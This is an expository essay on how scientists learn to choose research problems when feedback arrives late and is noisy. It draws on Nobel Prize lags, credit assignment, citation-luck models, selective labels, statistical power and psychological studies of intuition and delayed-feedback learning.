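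In 1971, Judah Folkman proposed treating cancer by stopping tumors from growing new blood vessels. According to Science-Based Medicine, it took thirty years for anyone to develop such a therapy for use in people. This delay is closer to what a researcher would want to know, because it runs from choosing a research direction to getting a practical result.

Outside medicine, researchers can measure the lag from a paper's publication to a patent that cites it. Findings tend to reach inventions in their own field sooner than those in other fields, much as novel papers are cited late and by other fields. A patent doesn't show that anyone makes or buys the invention. For manufactured products in the United States between 1975 and 1985, the lag from academic research to commercial sale was about seven years.

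### The lengthening wait for a Nobel Prize

A Nobel Prize is about as clear a judgment of a scientist's work as there is, and its date is public. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measures the time from the publication of the prize-winning work to the award. The table shows how much this delay has grown.

| Field | Over 20 years, prizes before 1940 | Over 20 years, prizes after 1985 | Within 10 years, prizes before 1940 | Within 10 years, prizes after 1985 |
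|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 11% | 60% | 61% | 15% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 52% | 48% | 18% |
| Physiology or medicine | 24% | 49% | 45% | 9% |

An exponential curve fitted to the lag grows by 1.2% a year in physics and 0.8% in chemistry and medicine, so the lag doubles about every 58 years in physics and every 87 years in the other two fields.

Because the lag has grown, averages over the whole history of the Nobel Prize understate its recent length. James (2025), in *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature*, reports mean lags of 18.2 years in physics, 16.0 in chemistry and 16.7 in medicine for 712 prize-winning papers. But the papers go back to 1887, and the average prize year is in the early 1970s. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* gives averages of 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine for the decade up to 2023.

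Becattini and colleagues suspect that the lag is growing because fundamental science produces fewer great discoveries than it used to, so committees reward older work. They note that committees can still act quickly, as with the prize for graphene. The network scientist Yian Yin suggests in Scientific American that breakthroughs may instead be increasing faster than the prizes available for them. On either account, much of the wait has little to do with finding out whether the work was good. If Yin is right, scientists may have agreed on a discovery's importance decades before it won a prize.

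The 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine is a good example. Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel shared it for helping create optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen nerve cells on and off. According to *The 2026 science Nobels went to decades-old discoveries* (Shoba, 2026), Hegemann began studying a light-seeking alga in the 1980s. He noticed that its electrical response to a flash was almost instant, and proposed that a single protein both detected the light and let the current through. He couldn't isolate the protein, but when the alga's gene sequences became available around 2001, he took two candidate genes to Nagel, who put them into frog eggs and measured a current when he shone light on them. They published the first protein in 2002 and the more useful second one in 2003.

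The Nobel came 23 or 24 years after the papers that made it possible, and about four decades after Hegemann decided to work on algae. Neither figure is his verdict lag, because neuroscientists took up the method within a few years of the 2003 paper, and he knew long before 2026 that the alga had been a good choice.

The same article dates the work behind all three science prizes of 2026 to between two and four decades ago. This includes the physics prize for IceCube, a detector of high-energy neutrinos at the South Pole. The IceCube team published its first evidence of neutrinos from beyond the solar system in 2013, so the physics prize fits that range only if the work is dated from the planning or construction of the detector.

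The choice of starting date makes an even bigger difference for the Higgs boson. Theorists predicted the particle in the 1960s, experimenters found it in 2012, and the Nobel Prize followed in 2013, so the lag is about half a century from the theory and one year from the observation. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) uses the later date, when a discovery is complete. Measured that way, things that scientists observed before they understood them took more than twice as long to win the prize as things they had predicted first. This makes sense, because scientists already know why a predicted discovery matters when it is confirmed.

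### The missing failures

All of these lags come from work that succeeded. Tracing backwards from a treatment, a patent or a prize misses both research that led nowhere and successes still to come. The Nobel figures also omit some of the longest waits, because the committees don't give the prize to the dead. Robert Brout, for example, was one of the theorists behind the Higgs boson but died before experimenters found it.

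The alternative is to start with a set of promising findings and follow them forwards. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues cite one such count of 101 very promising claims with clear clinical potential, published in major basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. By 2003 only five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those treatments was widely used. An average lag for those five would leave out the other 96, which may include some that had failed by 1985 and some that just needed more time.

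The typical lag among successful findings does little to help a researcher decide when to give up on an unused one. Suppose that five in a hundred findings eventually reach use, half of them within 17 years. After 17 years, 2.5 of the hundred are in use, and 2.5 of the remaining 97.5 will be later. An unused finding's chance of ever being used has therefore fallen from 5% to about 2.6%. After waiting for much of her career, the researcher has learned little, because the finding was already unlikely to be used. If it had started with an even chance, the same wait would have lowered that chance to 33%, which is more informative but still doesn't settle whether to give up.

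A researcher usually learns of a failure without waiting to see whether the work reaches practical use, for example from a trial in which the drug does nothing. That can take three years instead of twenty. But it requires an experiment that can rule the idea out, and it is much easier to show by experiment that a treatment doesn't work than that a question wasn't worth asking.

### Four fields compared

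For clinical medicine, the project length below comes from the median AIDS trial, and the verdict lag is the Hong Kong figure, which covers only successes and may include part of the research. The other entries are estimates. Those for machine learning start from Olah's three months and assume that other researchers can try a new method soon after it appears. Those for ecology are based on grant terms and on how long it takes before good papers can be told from ordinary ones by their citations. Large-instrument physics reverses the usual pattern. Its projects are very long but the verdict comes quickly, because physicists have to agree that a question matters before anyone will pay for the machine. An unexpected result from the same machine could take much longer to judge.

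| Field | Typical project length | Typical verdict lag |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3 to 12 months (estimated) | 1 to 3 years (estimated) |
| Ecology | 3 to 5 years (estimated) | 5 to 10 years (estimated) |
| Clinical medicine | 2.6 years (measured, AIDS trials) | 12 years (measured, successes only) |
| Physics with large instruments | 10 to 20 years (estimated) | Under 5 years for a predicted result (estimated) |

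## Credit assignment in research

After the verdict lag, a researcher still has to work out what caused the outcome. Ines made hundreds of decisions during her additive project, and her colleagues, reviewers and rivals made many more. She most wants to judge her choice of question, the decision furthest from the result.

### Which moment, and which part

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the credit assignment problem in 1961. A program that wins a chess game has made many decisions, and the win alone doesn't show which were good. Later researchers split the problem in two.

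*Temporal* credit assignment means working out which action in a long sequence earned the reward. Richard Sutton made it the subject of his 1984 dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Structural* credit assignment means working out which of the parts that acted together deserve the credit. Tavakoli applies the term to the components and internal decisions of a single learner in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*. Agogino applies it to the members of a team in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*.

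Ines faces both problems. If her additive succeeds, she may wonder whether the decision that mattered most was her choice of project in the first month or a change of dose in the eleventh. She may also wonder how much of the success came from her idea and how much from a student who built unusually good cells.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the temporal problem with a simple game. The player chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether she gets the reward. A player who credits whatever she did just before the reward will learn the wrong lesson. Research can be like this when the question was so good that any competent team would have succeeded, or so poor that none could have. The survey adds that as tasks grow more complex, each action affects a smaller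 part of the outcome, so good decisions become harder to tell from luck.

### Why did the project fail?

Suppose the cells with the additive do no better than the others. Ines may have picked the wrong question, because no additive of this kind can help. She may have picked a good question but executed it badly, for example by letting moisture into the cells. Her test may have been *underpowered*, with too few cells to detect a real improvement reliably. Or she may have done everything well and been unlucky. All four produce the same disappointing graph, but only the first is a reason to choose questions differently next time.

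Such a graph may reveal little if the test often misses real effects. Suppose Ines initially thought the additive had a 50% chance of working, and that her test wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time when there is none. If the test would detect a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance that the additive works to about 10%. If it would detect a real effect only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to 39%. With the weaker test, a negative result should hardly change her view of the additive, and should change her view of her own taste even less.

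### Why did it succeed?

Now suppose the paper has 200 citations after ten years. Since it was published, lithium has become expensive, the number of people working on sodium batteries has grown tenfold, and many middling papers on the subject have done well too. Ines can correct for this by comparing her paper with others on the same topic from the same year. But if she chose sodium because she expected lithium prices to rise, the correction removes credit she deserves for anticipating the field's growth. To tell foresight from luck, she needs to know her reasons at the time, which she can't learn from a citation count.

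Fame can also produce success. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior researcher. Some reviewers saw only the laureate's name on the paper, some saw only the junior author's, and some saw no name. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the junior author's name.

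The experiment used one paper in one field and measured reviewers' recommendations rather than citations. But the text was identical, so the 42-percentage-point difference came from the names alone. An established scientist may therefore get encouraging reviews for a project that would have been rejected if a newcomer had submitted it, and both would then learn the wrong thing about their choice of question.

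### Splitting impact into a person and luck

How much of a paper's success belongs to its author? Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, examined 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years. They measured a paper's impact by c₁₀, its citations ten years after publication, and split it into two factors:

c₁₀ = Q × p

Q is a fixed number for each scientist. The other factor, p, changes from paper to paper and follows the same distribution for everybody, so they call it luck. They had first tried a model without Q, in which scientists differed only in how many papers they wrote. It failed because physicists whose top papers were the most successful also tended to do better with their other papers, which luck alone wouldn't produce.

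Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log c₁₀ = log Q + log p, so one can compare how much each part varies. The variance of log p was 0.93 and that of log Q was 0.21. The two were uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 1.14, of which luck accounts for 82% and the scientist 18%.

In this model, a typical paper by a typical physicist gets about six citations in ten years. It would get about 17 if its luck were one standard deviation better, or about ten if its author's Q were one standard deviation higher instead. A lucky paper by an average physicist will therefore often get more citations than an ordinary paper by a very good one.

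Taste could account for more than 18% of a paper's success. Sinatra and colleagues interpret their model as each scientist picking a project at random and then improving it by a personal factor, Q, so that choosing is pure luck and Q is skill at making the most of a project. But the equation is equally consistent with Q reflecting the choice of project. A physicist who always picked projects with twice the potential and executed them averagely would have the same Q as one who picked at random and doubled the value of every project. Consistently good taste is therefore part of Q, but a single inspired choice is counted in p, the "luck" term, which covers everything that varies between papers by the same person, including the quality of her own decisions as well as outside circumstances such as referees and rivals.

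The split also depends on the sample. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 creative fields, including the careers of 1.2 million scientists. Among the scientific fields, luck's share of the variance ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy. These shares are lower than in the earlier sample, probably in part because the physicists in that sample had all survived at least twenty years of selection. People who have passed the same selection resemble each other more, which leaves less variation for Q to explain.

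It is also unclear what Q measures. Dashun Wang, who helped build the model, says in Kellogg Insight's *Why a Scientist's Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner* (2016) that people with a high Q are better at turning a topic into a highly cited paper, but not necessarily better researchers. The 2016 analysis found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to a scientist's Q, so a single brilliant colleague probably doesn't explain it. But the analysis couldn't determine how much education, institution or the size of a research community influences Q. Q would also reflect an author's fame, because fame carries over from one paper to the next.

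*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) goes further and questions whether Q has to reflect ability. Studies of misprints in reference lists suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' lists. The simplest model of random copying can't reproduce the lasting differences between scientists, but a modified version can. If copying does explain these differences, even a long run of successes is weaker evidence of good judgement than it appears.

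### The random timing of the best paper

Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications, which they call the *random-impact rule*. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists tend to publish their most cited paper in the first two decades of their careers. But when the team shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, this pattern stayed the same, so it comes from how many papers physicists publish at each stage, not from the papers' quality. The rule also held in six other disciplines, from biology to economics.

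Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists and confirmed that each of a scientist's three biggest hits, taken separately, falls at random in the sequence of their papers. But the top two papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance, so the hits don't fall independently of each other.

To explain the clustering, Liu and colleagues replaced the scientist's constant level of performance with two levels. In their model, a scientist works at her usual level for most of her career and at a higher level during a single streak that begins at a random point. About 90% of the scientists had at least one such streak, and two thirds of those had exactly one. A streak typically lasted around 3.7 years. Because a top paper is likely to fall within the streak, and the streak can start at any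 point, the top paper's position in a career looks random even though top papers cluster together.

This undermines the idea that Q stays constant, but it doesn't look much like learning either. A scientist who had learned to choose better should keep the ability, but performance after a streak falls back to about its earlier level. The scientists also published no more than usual during their streaks. A streak may follow from one good choice. If Ines found a productive question and wrote five papers about it, all five could do well because of that choice. Counting them as five successes would overstate the evidence for her taste.

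### Does taste fail to improve?

If scientists learned to pick better questions, one would expect their later papers to do better. For a scientist with fifty papers, a 20% rise in citations between the first half and the second would put her top paper in the second half about 60% of the time instead of 50%. A shift of that size would be obvious in a sample of thousands. The random-impact rule is therefore real evidence that citations per paper don't rise much with experience. (For an individual the evidence is weaker. With 25 papers in each half, luck alone can make one half's typical citations about 70% higher than the other's.)

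But a scientist's taste could improve without raising their citations per paper. Experienced scientists may take on harder problems, which succeed less often even when chosen well. They may also have less energy, or spend their time on administration and leave the experiments to others. The weakness of this explanation is that the gain from better judgement would have to cancel out these losses almost exactly, in several disciplines and in careers of different lengths.

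When a supervisor picks a young scientist's first projects, as often happens, the early papers partly reflect the supervisor's taste and the later ones the scientist's own. If the later papers did only as well as the early ones, that would still mean the scientist had caught up with a more experienced person. The sample could also hide improvement, because scientists whose early papers did well were slightly more likely to stay in academia. This makes the early work of scientists with long careers look better than early work in general.

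Better taste could also lead to more papers instead of better ones. A scientist who recognizes after two months that a project is hopeless has time for another, but the dropped project produces no paper, so the improvement can't show up in an average over published papers. The yearly output of the high-impact physicists nearly tripled over their careers. Larger groups and more money may explain much of that increase, but better judgement could explain some of it.

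The random-timing result therefore makes it hard to believe that ordinary experience makes scientists much better at choosing problems, at least as measured by citations, though it doesn't show that taste stays fixed. Large gains would also be unlikely if scientists get too few clear outcomes to learn from.

### The projects nobody tried

Even a perfect explanation of every project Ines completed would leave out the ones she turned down. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Data have *selective labels* when people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. For example, a judge can find out whether a defendant would return for his court date only if she releases him on bail.

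D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a company that made small loans and wanted to know whether a computer model could choose borrowers better than its loan officers. Where the officers had approved a loan that the model would have refused, he could check whether the borrower repaid. Where the officers had refused a loan that the model would have approved, no loan had been made, so there was no repayment to check. He could therefore easily test whether the model was right to be stricter than the officers, but not whether it was right to be more generous.

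Suppose that Ines has had a hundred research ideas, pursued twenty of them, and succeeded with three, a hit rate of 15%. A colleague proposes a different rule for choosing, which would also have selected twenty of the hundred. Ines pursued five of those, and one succeeded. The other fifteen have no outcomes because she didn't pursue them. His rule's hit rate would be 5% if all fifteen had failed and 80% if all had succeeded, so her record can't show whether his rule is better or worse than her way of choosing.

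Ines could estimate how well a rejected idea would have done from the result of a similar one she tried, but D'Amour points out that people often base decisions on things they don't record. Ines may have rejected an idea because of a remark at a conference or a bad feeling about the equipment. The rejected ideas were worse than they look on paper if those reasons were good, but some may have been better if the reasons were prejudices.

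Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial remedy called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are on record. The algorithm picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the evaluator then compares how many of the defendants released by each failed to appear. A generous research funder's records could similarly show which of its projects a stricter funder should have dropped. This works only if the two decision-makers faced similar cases, and researchers in different laboratories seldom have similar ideas. Contraction also can't evaluate a rule that favors ideas nobody funded, and better taste may matter most for those ideas.

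### How many projects it takes to compare two strategies

The simplest way around selective labels is to try both strategies. Ines could choose half of her projects by asking what manufacturers need and half by following her own curiosity, then compare the hit rates. But how many projects would she have to finish before the comparison meant anything?

Statisticians have a standard formula for this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two hit rates and p̄ their average. The number of projects needed under each strategy is

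n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of announcing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For hit rates of 10% and 15%, the first term in the brackets is 0.917 and the second is 0.392. The square of their sum is 1.712, and dividing by 0.05² gives 685.

| Hit rates to tell apart | Projects needed under each strategy |
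|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 685 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 40% | 32 |
| 10% and 60% | 14 |

At eighteen months per project, Ines would finish about 27 projects in forty years. If she divided them equally between the strategies, by retirement she could reliably tell a hit rate of 10% from one of 60%. To tell 10% from 15%, she would need 1,370 projects, which would take about two thousand years. The smaller difference is still valuable because it means 50% more hits. A research field with thousands of scientists would benefit greatly from it, but none of them could detect it in their own results.

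These are the standards for a publishable finding, and a person may reasonably act on weaker evidence. Suppose Ines adopts whichever strategy has produced more hits after thirteen projects each. If the true rates are 10% and 40%, the better strategy will be ahead about 95% of the time. If they are 10% and 15%, it will be ahead 53% of the time, tied 23% and behind 24%. She would still do better by following her results than by ignoring them, but about a quarter of the time she would choose the worse strategy after a lifetime of careful comparison.

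A researcher can learn somewhat more from her record by comparing citation counts instead of counting hits. If luck affects her citations as much as Sinatra and colleagues found among physicists, she needs about 30 papers under each strategy to detect that one of them doubles a paper's citations, and about 440 under each to detect a 20% increase. Many scientists write more than the 60 papers needed to detect a doubling, but that may not be enough, because the calculation assumes that papers are independent, and papers that follow from the same choice of question are not.

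One career can therefore reveal large differences in judgement, such as a habit of picking problems that almost never work out or a kind of project that succeeds several times as often as the rest. The differences that probably separate most competent researchers are too small to detect in one career, at least from a count of successes and failures.

### What a post-mortem adds

A count of successes uses very little of what happens in a project. In information theory, one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. When only one project in ten succeeds, learning whether a project succeeded gives about 0.47 bits on average, because failure was already likely. The outcomes of Ines's 27 projects would give her less than 13 bits in total.

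A detailed post-mortem can recover much more. Suppose the additive fails and Ines takes the cells apart. She finds that the seal leaked in a third of them, which is a fault of execution and no reason to doubt the question. In the intact cells, the capacity loss began at the opposite electrode from the one she had assumed. She had relied on the same assumption when she put two other projects on her list, so a single failure can correct her opinion of all three. She doesn't need 685 repetitions to learn this, because she observed the cause directly instead of inferring it from a difference in hit rates.

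Ines can also look for the moment when the project's prospects changed. In reinforcement learning, *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, a later work by Sutton, describes methods that learn from the change between one prediction and the next instead of waiting for the final outcome. A researcher can do something similar by recording predictions in a notebook. Suppose Ines writes down a 20% chance that a manufacturer will ever use the additive, raises it to 35% after the first good test, then cuts it to 5% in month fourteen when she learns what the additive costs to make. The biggest change came from a price she could have looked up in an afternoon. She can check the cost before starting her next project, without waiting to see what happens to this additive.

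This method works only as well as her predictions. If she never thinks about the cost, none of her predictions will reflect it, and she will see nothing wrong in the notebook. She also has to write the predictions down before she knows the outcome, because afterward she can easily invent a convincing explanation for it.

Post-mortems are most useful for finding causes that leave physical traces, such as a leaking seal, or that contradict a definite belief, such as an assumed mechanism. They are much less useful for judging a gamble. If a researcher took on a project she believed had a one-in-ten chance of success and it failed, even a flawless investigation wouldn't show whether the chance was one in ten or one in fifty.

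## How people learn when feedback is late and noisy

People become good at some difficult judgements without counting their successes. An experienced nurse senses that a baby is ill, and a chess master sees a strong move at a glance. If research taste improves mainly by seeing outcomes, then choosing research must be a judgement of this kind. Psychologists have studied when experience produces real skill and when it only makes people more confident.

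### When experience produces good intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition was remarkably good. When the two compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Both regard skilled intuition as recognition. Something in a situation reminds the expert of what she has seen before, and her memory supplies the answer. This works when the environment is regular enough to offer valid clues about what will happen and the person has had long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

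Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified the clues they had used, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

An environment can be regular without being predictable in every case. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets pay off on average, and he plays enough hands to learn which bets are better. Long-term political forecasting lacks this regularity. In a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

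In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein discuss, James Shanteau sorted professions by whether their experienced members performed well. Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did not. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is typical, so the fact that physicists were on the first list doesn't show whether they are good at choosing what to study.

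The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished *kind* learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from *wicked* ones, where it is missing or misleading. In his examples, quoted in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015), a meteorologist soon learns whether it rained, while an emergency-room physician often never learns how her patients fared after they left.

Feedback can also mislead when the judgement affects the outcome. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could spot patients who were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. A famous scientist can be misled in a similar but harmless way. If other groups take up a topic because she chose it, the citations that follow will seem to confirm that she chose well.

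### How far research meets the conditions

Experiment design meets both conditions fairly well. Moisture that ruins a battery cell this year will ruin one next year, and Ines finds out within weeks whether a cell has failed. Over her career she may run thousands of tests, enough to learn to recognize a faulty one.

Some design choices, such as sample size, are harder to learn. In 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked sophisticated methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many subjects they would use in psychological experiments. Their intuitive answers broke rules they knew. Experience may not correct this error, because the result of an underpowered study doesn't show that the study was too small.

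Researchers choose problems in an environment that is only partly regular. Some clues probably stay useful for decades, such as whether anyone has the tools to answer the question or whether the product would cost too much to make. But a problem's importance also depends on later inventions and on what other people decide to study, which may be about as hard to forecast as politics.

Research falls much further short of Kahneman and Klein's requirements for practice and feedback. A strong chess player needs about a decade of serious play to learn 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Ines will finish about 27 projects in forty years. She learns how each choice turned out six and a half years after making it, and the result also reflects luck and other people's work.

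Kahneman and Klein describe a similar split among finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but only "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term failures. Their well-founded confidence in their short-term judgements can spread to their long-term ones. If a senior scientist's hunches about experiments usually prove right, she and her students may likewise trust her hunches about research problems more than they should.

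Where the clues are real but weak, a statistical method may pick them up even if people can't learn them from experience. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical method was better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in only eight. Its advantages are that it can detect weak regularities and apply them consistently. But it needs many similar cases with a measurable outcome, and conditions that don't change too quickly. Research only partly meets these requirements, though a database of thousands of projects comes closer to meeting them than one person's memory does.

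### Noise without delay

Even prompt feedback can be hard to learn from if it is noisy. In one type of experiment, people see several numerical clues, predict an outcome, and are then told the true value. Paul Hoffman and colleagues used three clues and made 12% of the variation in the outcome random. A perfect learner's predictions would have correlated 0.94 with the outcomes. After 200 rounds, the average participant reached 0.21, which corresponds to explaining about 4% of the variation, compared with 88% for a perfect learner.

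The psychologist Berndt Brehmer reviewed many such experiments, including his own, in *In One Word: Not from Experience* (1980). He concluded that people fail to learn the best strategy even after a great deal of practice, because they don't understand probabilistic relationships well. They tend to look for a rule that works every time. When a correct rule fails once, they drop it, try others, and often return later to one they had already rejected.

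This habit would be harmful in research. Suppose that checking manufacturing costs first would double Ines's success rate from 10% to 20%. Even with this rule, four out of five projects would fail, and there is a 51% chance that the first three would all fail. If she drops any rule after three failures in a row, she is about as likely as not to drop this one before it produces a success.

Brehmer's conclusion does not hold for all experience, since nurses and poker players do learn from uncertain outcomes. His participants worked with abstract numbers and had little reason to expect one clue to matter more than another. A chemist's theories about why an additive should work leave far fewer rules worth considering. But theories help only if they are roughly right, and a wrong one can make noisy results easier to explain away.

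### Why confidence grows anyway

People often become more confident without becoming more accurate. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate and could foresee how well they would do. He later called this the *illusion of validity*.

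In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth explained how experience can sustain the illusion. Because of selective labels, people can usually count successes only among the options they accepted. That number depends on the quality of their judgement, but also on how often options succeed in general and on what people do after choosing.

Suppose Ines has 100 ideas, 60% of which would lead to a publishable paper, and she picks 20 at random. About 12 would lead to papers without extra effort, but if working hard on all 20 raises the success rate to 75%, she will publish about 15. She may feel that she is good at picking ideas, even though she picked at random. To discover her mistake, she would have to know that about 48 of the 80 ideas she turned down would also have been publishable, even without extra effort.

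A researcher could in principle allow for what she hasn't seen, but many people don't. Benjamin Enke's *What you see is all there is* reports experiments in which a substantial fraction of participants estimated an average only from the information in front of them, even though it had been selected in a way that made it unrepresentative. For many, the missing information didn't come to mind. Those were short laboratory tasks with a correct answer. Rejected research ideas are much easier to forget, because most leave only a line in a notebook.

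### Managing a system that responds late

In a second group of experiments, people make decisions whose effects are delayed. For *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sterman (1989) asked 49 people to manage a simulated capital equipment industry. They included students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, professional economists and several company presidents. Each turn represented two years, and the only decision was how much new production capacity to order. Capacity arrived after a delay, and orders for it added to the industry's own workload.

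The industry began in balance. In the third turn, outside orders rose from 450 units to 500 and stayed there. Players were scored on the average gap between capacity and the production needed. The best response restores balance in five turns and scores 19. The players averaged 591, or 432 without one extreme case, and only four of them had restored balance by the end of the 36 turns.

A typical player saw a shortage and ordered more capacity. The shortage grew, partly because of his own order, so he ordered more again, even though the screen always showed his undelivered orders. When everything arrived, capacity had risen from 500 units to more than 1,600, and demand had collapsed.

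In Sterman's (1987) *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, people running a simulated beer distribution business overlooked the orders already on their way and mostly blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves. Sterman compares overlooking these orders to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because one is still hungry. Research funders could make the same mistake. If a new field has produced few results after three years, a funder may double the field's budget just before the first grants begin to produce results, and then conclude that the increase worked.

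These experiments show how badly people control a delayed system the first time, but they are weaker evidence about learning, which takes repeated attempts. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, Paich and Sterman (1993) had participants repeatedly manage a new product in a simulated market. Practice improved their average results but didn't reduce the harm from more complex causal links in the market.

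It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from delay itself. *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989) found that people did worse when their own decisions had stronger side effects on the system, but could not show that longer delays mattered. *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) later found that delays did make decisions worse.

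### Learners who misjudge the delay

Computer models can separate the delay from other human weaknesses. In *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, a 2002 conference paper, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman simulated a factory manager who divides 100 units of staff time among three activities, such as production, maintenance and process improvement. The payoff is

payoff = A₁^(1/2) × A₂^(1/3) × A₃^(1/6)

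where each A is the time spent on one activity. The best split is 50, 33.3 and 16.7, which gives a payoff of about 36.4. The problem is easy, because there is one best answer, it never changes, and any step towards it improves the payoff.

They tested four learning methods of increasing sophistication. The first does more of whatever preceded high payoffs. The second tries small random changes and keeps those that help. The third tracks which activities rise and fall with the payoff. The fourth starts with the correct form of the equation and only estimates the exponents from the data.

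Without delays, all four averaged between 94% and almost 100% of the best payoff after 240 rounds. The team then delayed the effect of the most important activity by up to sixteen rounds, while the learners still treated it as immediate. As the delay grew, all four eventually did worse than picking a random split and never changing it, which gives 74.5% of the best payoff on average. Many learners also settled on a poor split and stopped exploring.

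The learners failed because they credited each payoff to the wrong decisions. *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009) reports that all four learning methods reliably find the best split if they judge the delay correctly, so a long wait doesn't in itself make learning impossible. For researchers, the danger is treating an early result as final. Highly novel papers look like poor bets in their first three years of citations and like good ones later, so a scientist who judges her projects after two years resembles the learners who assumed there was no delay.

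The model is too pessimistic in that its learners could never revise their beliefs about the delay, whereas a person might notice that something was wrong. But it is too optimistic about the feedback available, because its learners adjusted over 240 rounds with perfectly measured payoffs, while Ines has 27 projects with noisy payoffs. She also can't look up the right delay, because it varies from paper to paper.

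Longer delays also increase the number of possible explanations. In *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, Rahmandad (2008) shows that the complexity of the learning problem grows exponentially with the delay. If Ines chooses between a safe and a daring project each time, and her reputation today depends on her last five choices, she has to distinguish between 32 possible histories. If it depends on her last ten, there are 1,024.

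### Delay pushes people towards quick returns

Experiments with people support the same conclusion. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* describes a simulated service firm that could succeed either by keeping labor cheap and jobs simple or by paying well and building a skilled workforce. The second strategy was 50% more profitable in the long run, but it cost money before it paid off. The 249 participants practised for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters each and then chose a strategy.

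Participants with longer delays chose strategies closer to cheap labor and earned significantly less. Random variation in profits also hurt performance when delays were short, but it made hardly any difference when they were long, perhaps because those participants had learned so little that noise couldn't make them do much worse. Still, delay was far from decisive for any one person, since delay, noise and the participants' backgrounds together accounted for only 7% of the differences in performance.

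In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2023) ran two experiments with this kind of simulation, which are among the few to compare experienced managers with other people. They found that long delays pushed both groups towards quick returns. Delay and uncertainty also made people stick to the strategies they believed in at the start. The managers were more confident in their initial beliefs, so they did worse than the general participants when the firm didn't work as they expected. If scientists behave similarly, experience could slow learning about problem choice in a field that has changed.

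### When waiting does no harm

Delayed feedback sometimes helps. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) had students read short passages, take a multiple-choice test, and get the correct answers either immediately or after a delay. On a later test, the students remembered more of the answers they had received after a delay. Mullet and colleagues (2014) found a similar benefit in a university engineering course, where students did better in exams when feedback on their homework came a week late.

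Late feedback probably helped these students because they returned to the material after they had begun to forget it, and spaced study improves memory. But they knew which question each answer belonged to, and the answers they were given were correct. A scientist who gets feedback after six years has to work out what it applies to, and she may have forgotten why she chose the project.

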